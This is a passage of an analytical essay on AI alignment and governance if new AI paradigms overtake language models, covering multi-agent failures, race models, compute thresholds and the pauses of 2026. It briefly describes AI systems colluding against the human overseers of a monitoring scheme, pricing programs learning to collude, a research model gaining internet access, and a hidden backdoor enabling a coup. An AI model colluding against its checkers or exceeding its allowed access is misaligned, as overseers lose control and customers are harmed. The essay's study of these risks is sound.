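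Humans complicate the claim that goal-seeking leads to ruthlessness. Byrnes thinks human brains rely on reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people care about others. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward function, and guesses that the relevant part would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code. AI programmers could write similar code directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly. He is therefore less pessimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky, though nobody yet knows what the code should be.

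Some more optimistic people agree with Byrnes that language models are important. *How hard a problem is alignment?* says its author has become less worried over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. It argues that some earlier concerns don't apply to these models. Those concerns could return with a system that learned differently.

Byrnes argues persuasively that Claude's good behaviour is weak evidence about an AI that never learned from human text. His claim that such an AI would be ruthless by default is less well supported, because experience with reinforcement learning comes mostly from much simpler systems. That claim also wouldn't apply equally to every alternative. He thinks LeCun's proposed design and Silver and Sutton's programme both have unsolved alignment problems, but an accurate brain emulation should inherit the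 social instincts of the person it copied, and AlphaFold doesn't make plans.

### Failures that involve many systems

Even aligned AI systems can cause harm together. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to pursue it. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want, as when competing companies keep prices high.

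The clearest example of miscoordination comes from an experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5 in simulated traffic. One had been trained to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Both versions were the same kind of AI, so miscoordination doesn't require several kinds. But having several kinds could make it worse, because they might lack the common language that language models can use to discuss their plans.

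Agents can come into conflict even when each does exactly what its owner wants, because owners want different things. Hammond and colleagues describe tests in which groups of language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models preserved the resource only 54% of the time. In another experiment, successive generations of agents could adopt strategies that had worked for earlier ones. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, while groups of Gemini models often cooperated less than 60% of the time. These were older models, but the result suggests AI systems from the same paradigm can have quite different dispositions.

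The best evidence of collusion comes from much simpler AI. After German petrol stations began using automatic pricing software, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The programs had apparently learned to avoid competing on price without instructions to do so.

Similarity between AIs can make both good and bad cooperation easier. An agent that faces a copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. That could prevent a conflict, but it could also help two pricing programs cheat customers. A safety scheme in which one AI checks another also works less well if the two cooperate against the people in charge. A checker from a different paradigm might be less likely to do this, but it might have trouble understanding what it was checking.

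Some failures require neither shared nor competing goals. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. A small error rate can therefore become a serious problem when many systems rely on one another's work, even if they are all copies of one model.

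In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could turn this sort of interaction into a catastrophe. In his "production web", companies gradually hand their work to AI systems that aim to maximise output. The systems trade with one another, and anyone who tries to slow down falls behind. Eventually the systems use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as clean water and oxygen. No system aims to kill anyone, and turning off one company's AI would leave the others running.

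Critch's scenario requires many competing systems, but they could all belong to one paradigm. The systems must also have badly chosen aims, since one that aimed to protect its owner's welfare would object to using up the owner's drinking water. The early damage might alert governments in time to intervene. But competition would put any company or country that acted alone at a disadvantage, so aligning each system with its owner's immediate instructions would not be enough to prevent the harm.

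In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a different collective danger. They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. They call this "patchwork AGI". The agents could all belong to one paradigm or to several.

Testing each agent separately might miss what the agents could do together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges a related weakness in its measures against misuse, which assume that dangerous abilities will appear in leading models from a few central developers. If the danger came from a combination of simple components, a criminal could rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards.

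*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes that agents trade in controlled markets, with records of their transactions, ways to track their reputations, and human oversight. It calls these markets "sandbox economies" and classifies them partly by how easily activity can cross their boundaries. In a completely open market, the agents would be taking part in the human economy. A closed market would be safer for experiments, but its agents couldn't do most of the work people want from them because they couldn't affect the outside world.

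### The order of arrival

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks whether it would be better for whole brain emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI. Emulations might be easier to understand, because researchers could compare them with people, and they would inherit human motives. They might also lead to a slower transition, giving society longer to adapt. Fast emulations of good researchers could then help solve AI alignment.

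His main worry was that this order would involve two dangerous transitions, first the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of superintelligent AI. If a well-aligned superintelligence came first, it could help people manage emulation safely, so they would have to survive only one transition without such help.

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that emulation carries a 5% risk of its own. If *r* is the risk from AI after emulation, the total risk with emulation first is

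0.05 + 0.95*r*.

Developing emulation first is safer only if *r* is below about 16%. Emulation would therefore have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth to make up for its own risk. Bostrom also worried that work on emulation might fail to produce a faithful copy of a brain, but reveal enough about how brains learn for someone to build a brain-like AI with unfamiliar motives, which is close to the AI Byrnes fears. Speeding up work on emulation could therefore produce this more dangerous kind of AI first.

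The same reasoning applies to Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would try to understand the world without having goals of its own or acting to change it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities where it is uncertain. Today's language models learn to continue what people write, but a Scientist AI would treat text as evidence about its author and the world.

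If a powerful Scientist AI came before superhuman agents, people could use it to study how to build them safely. This would reduce total risk only if its help outweighed the new dangers it created. For example, someone could ask it how to make a weapon, or a programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers, which would make the Scientist AI part of an agent.

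Companies already sell agents that work for days, so Scientist AI can no longer come before all agents. It could still arrive before the first superhuman agents, but developers have a strong commercial reason not to wait for it. Bengio and colleagues also propose using it alongside agents, to estimate the probability that an agent's action would cause serious harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Developers could keep building agents under this plan, but they would have to accept the Scientist AI's decisions, and it would have to understand the agents' actions well enough to judge them. Because it would be trained differently, it might detect dangers that the agents miss.

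If Byrnes is right that a new paradigm will overtake language models, the world could face two transitions even without emulation or Scientist AI. Language models would transform society first, and something harder to align would follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects aligned AI systems to help align their successors, which could make the second transition safer. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models were basically fine but not competent enough to make a huge difference to alignment work. They have since become much better at research, which weakens his objection, but they would still have to help align a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

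## What several kinds of AI would mean for competition and regulation

Making a new kind of AI safe takes time, and a developer with rivals may be unwilling to spend it. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of this problem. Most of these models account for the number of competitors but not for whether they all use the same method.

### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success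 at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If both start with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and this gain is worth 0.01 × *s*. The change also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs 0.005 because it wins half the time. At complete safety the gain is twice the cost, so both teams cut corners until *s* reaches one half. In general, they stop at

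*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, so *s* falls to 0.2. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
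| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More hostility and more teams raise the risk in every row. Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are the safest. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, because its rival would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level. If the two teams start nearly level, the leader takes almost no precautions.

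Extra teams reduce the chance of disaster in one case, where each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than cutting corners (µ = 10). The chance is then 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the highest score doesn't always win. In this version, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads nearly always decide the race. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this usually outweighs the danger when they learn they are close.

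*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power the companies devote to improving their models would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the starting share, would cut the risk only to 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate how much speed could matter and are not a forecast.

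### Rivals that use different methods

Language-model companies can judge one another fairly well by testing public models, though they can't see the unreleased ones. No common test compares Claude with the superlearner that David Silver's company hopes to build, and AMI Labs won't discuss its products. A race between paradigms would therefore be closer to the top row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in that position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it, and people developing new paradigms are still in that position.

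Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives another reason to expect less corner-cutting. Small leads are most likely to decide a race when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each new language model is. Luck matters more when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, as they do with most of the alternatives.

Using different technologies can also make it less valuable to release a product first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release an AI now or test it for longer. In the simplest version, where testing reveals every flaw, a head start is valuable only if both products are safe, because if only one is safe, it gets the whole market even if it was released second. Suppose each product has a 60% chance of being safe. If the risks are independent, both are safe 36% of the time. If the products are so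 alike that they share every flaw, both are safe 60% of the time, which makes a head start two-thirds more valuable. The model lets companies withdraw an unsafe product, so we can infer little from it about a superhuman system that nobody could switch off.

Ignorance of what a rival is doing looks much worse once companies can watch one another and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If the risk is high enough, each wants to stop provided the other does too. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop. When they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. They will certainly continue if each has too little trust that the other is willing to stop.

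*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a company that breaks it can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. A language-model company might not recognise progress in a system that learned from robots, and would have trouble confirming that work on it had stopped.

People may also assume the worst about rivals they can't see. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu and colleagues). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players in a two-person game to make unsafe choices. A company that wrongly believed a secretive rival was ahead might also make unsafe choices.

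Ignorance therefore probably helps only if no agreement is possible. Sharing research, one possible remedy, would also work less well if companies used different paradigms. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings at once, because none can then get ahead. But findings from one paradigm are less useful in another, so each company could publish and still keep its lead in its own method.

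### Rules that assume expensive training

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act will not take full effect until 2028, but its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

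The threshold dates from 2023. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

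Some capable models already fall below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. The K2 flagship uses 23 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning, or roughly a quarter of the threshold.

If Steven Byrnes is right that the next paradigm will need very little computation, systems built on it would fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. One of his readers estimated the lifetime computation of a human brain at 3% of that threshold, and a single graphics card would need more than 3,000 years to reach it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system. A threshold low enough to cover these systems would also cover many ordinary models, and regulators would still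 have to find all the developers.

The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. This power suits a new paradigm better because it doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train the model. But somebody would have to notice the model in time, and Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take very little work.

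Export controls on chips are a similar bet. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to make it harder for Chinese developers to train leading models. If one graphics card could train the new kind of AI, China would already have far more hardware than it needed for training. The controls might still limit how many copies China could run, but Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by the time anyone can build one, and 1% of those chips would run millions of copies.

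If Byrnes underestimates the computation needed, both policies make much more sense. There would still be few developers of leading models, and their data centres are hard to hide. A general-purpose model from a new paradigm would also cross the European threshold if it needed as much computation as a leading language model, whatever it had learned from. A robot controller that needed as much might not be covered, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

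Even if training is expensive, compute thresholds and export controls become less effective over time. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, and a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's models in about two years. Regulators would need to revise the threshold regularly, and export controls would mostly delay rivals rather than stop them.

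### The pauses of 2026

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh infer that each company would like to slow down if its rivals did the same.

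Amodei called for slower AI development in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted outside evaluators and a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon supported slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

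Two companies then slowed down separately. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

OpenAI's pause, the first of the two, suggests that a leading company can stop briefly without losing its position, since OpenAI tied Anthropic's record on Epoch AI's capabilities index less than seven weeks after resuming. But neither company waited for a rival to join it, and the two pauses didn't overlap, so they are poor evidence that companies can coordinate. Both pauses were also short, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

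A company might pause even during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader can do best by advancing some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stopping until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing. If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race without stopping. If it is high, racing at full speed no longer makes sense for either. At intermediate levels, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

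Slowing down one company also achieves much less than a rule for all of them. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way to it. Gan sees the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. No company working mainly on an alternative paradigm signed it.

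### Whether a slowdown would help other approaches

Byrnes warns that campaigns against AI focus on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models can present themselves as allies. They describe their methods as more controllable, robust or interpretable. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere but considers their work the most dangerous kind of AI research.

A slowdown in language models could move money and talent towards other kinds of AI. Scott Alexander expects leading laboratories to try alternatives if language models stall, and a legal limit on large training runs might have the same effect. Small experiments would still be legal, and Byrnes expects those to produce the next paradigm. Even a slight shift in investment could make a large difference to the alternatives, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion, about five times what AMI Labs and World Labs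 raised together.

There is little sign of such a shift yet. AMI Labs and World Labs raised their money while language-model developers were still expanding quickly, so investors didn't need a slowdown to become interested. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this well, since few researchers would change fields over an eleven-day halt or a six-week delay. Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research, so its staff can work on new ideas without leaving.

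If Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, talent matters more than money. A few people with a graphics card would gain little from another $10 billion, but a thousand more researchers looking for the same idea might find it much sooner. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict this research directly, by regulating people who experiment with small models and publish the results, that discussing it is a waste of time.

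### Many contenders or few

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since a race with fewer teams is usually safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

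Fewer parties can also agree more easily. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all accept is 73% with three parties and 35% with ten. With tens of thousands, it is practically zero. A second kind of AI would add to the number of parties only if it came from outside the companies developing the first.

The main argument for having many contenders is that no one should have unchecked power. When Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, he argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, says that whoever controlled a superintelligence could ignore courts and elections. It adds that even a country that won the race might lose its democracy to a sudden coup, which could be carried out by an engineer who had hidden a backdoor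 in the system. Critics of government intervention, including the writer Cory Doctorow, worry that rules meant to slow AI would mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

Having many contenders prevents domination only if several remain strong enough to resist the leader. It also gives dangerous technology to more people. If tens of thousands of actors could train a superhuman system, some of them would probably be careless or malicious, and a balance of power among the rest might not stop them.

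Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a middle course in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want a few powerful states to deter one another, while export controls and better security keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. A state that saw a rival close to dominance could sabotage the rival's AI projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. This threat would deter states from trying to dominate. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

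Deterrence of this kind also depends on training being expensive. A state can watch a large data centre and threaten to destroy it, but it can't do the same to graphics cards in thousands of private homes. An unfamiliar paradigm might leave rivals unsure when to act, so they could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project.

Some critics reject the assumption that states must race. If racing were the best choice whatever the other side did, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides would race even though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a state's interest, because it adds to the risks, has smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes the opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy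 and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The alternative is a negotiated agreement, which has some but not all of the support it would need. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the European Union's backing. The US government opposes international regulation, and President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax". If such a body could inspect large data centres, it could check whether the main language-model developers were keeping to an agreed pace, but it would need some other way to find a small team training a new kind of AI on ordinary hardware.
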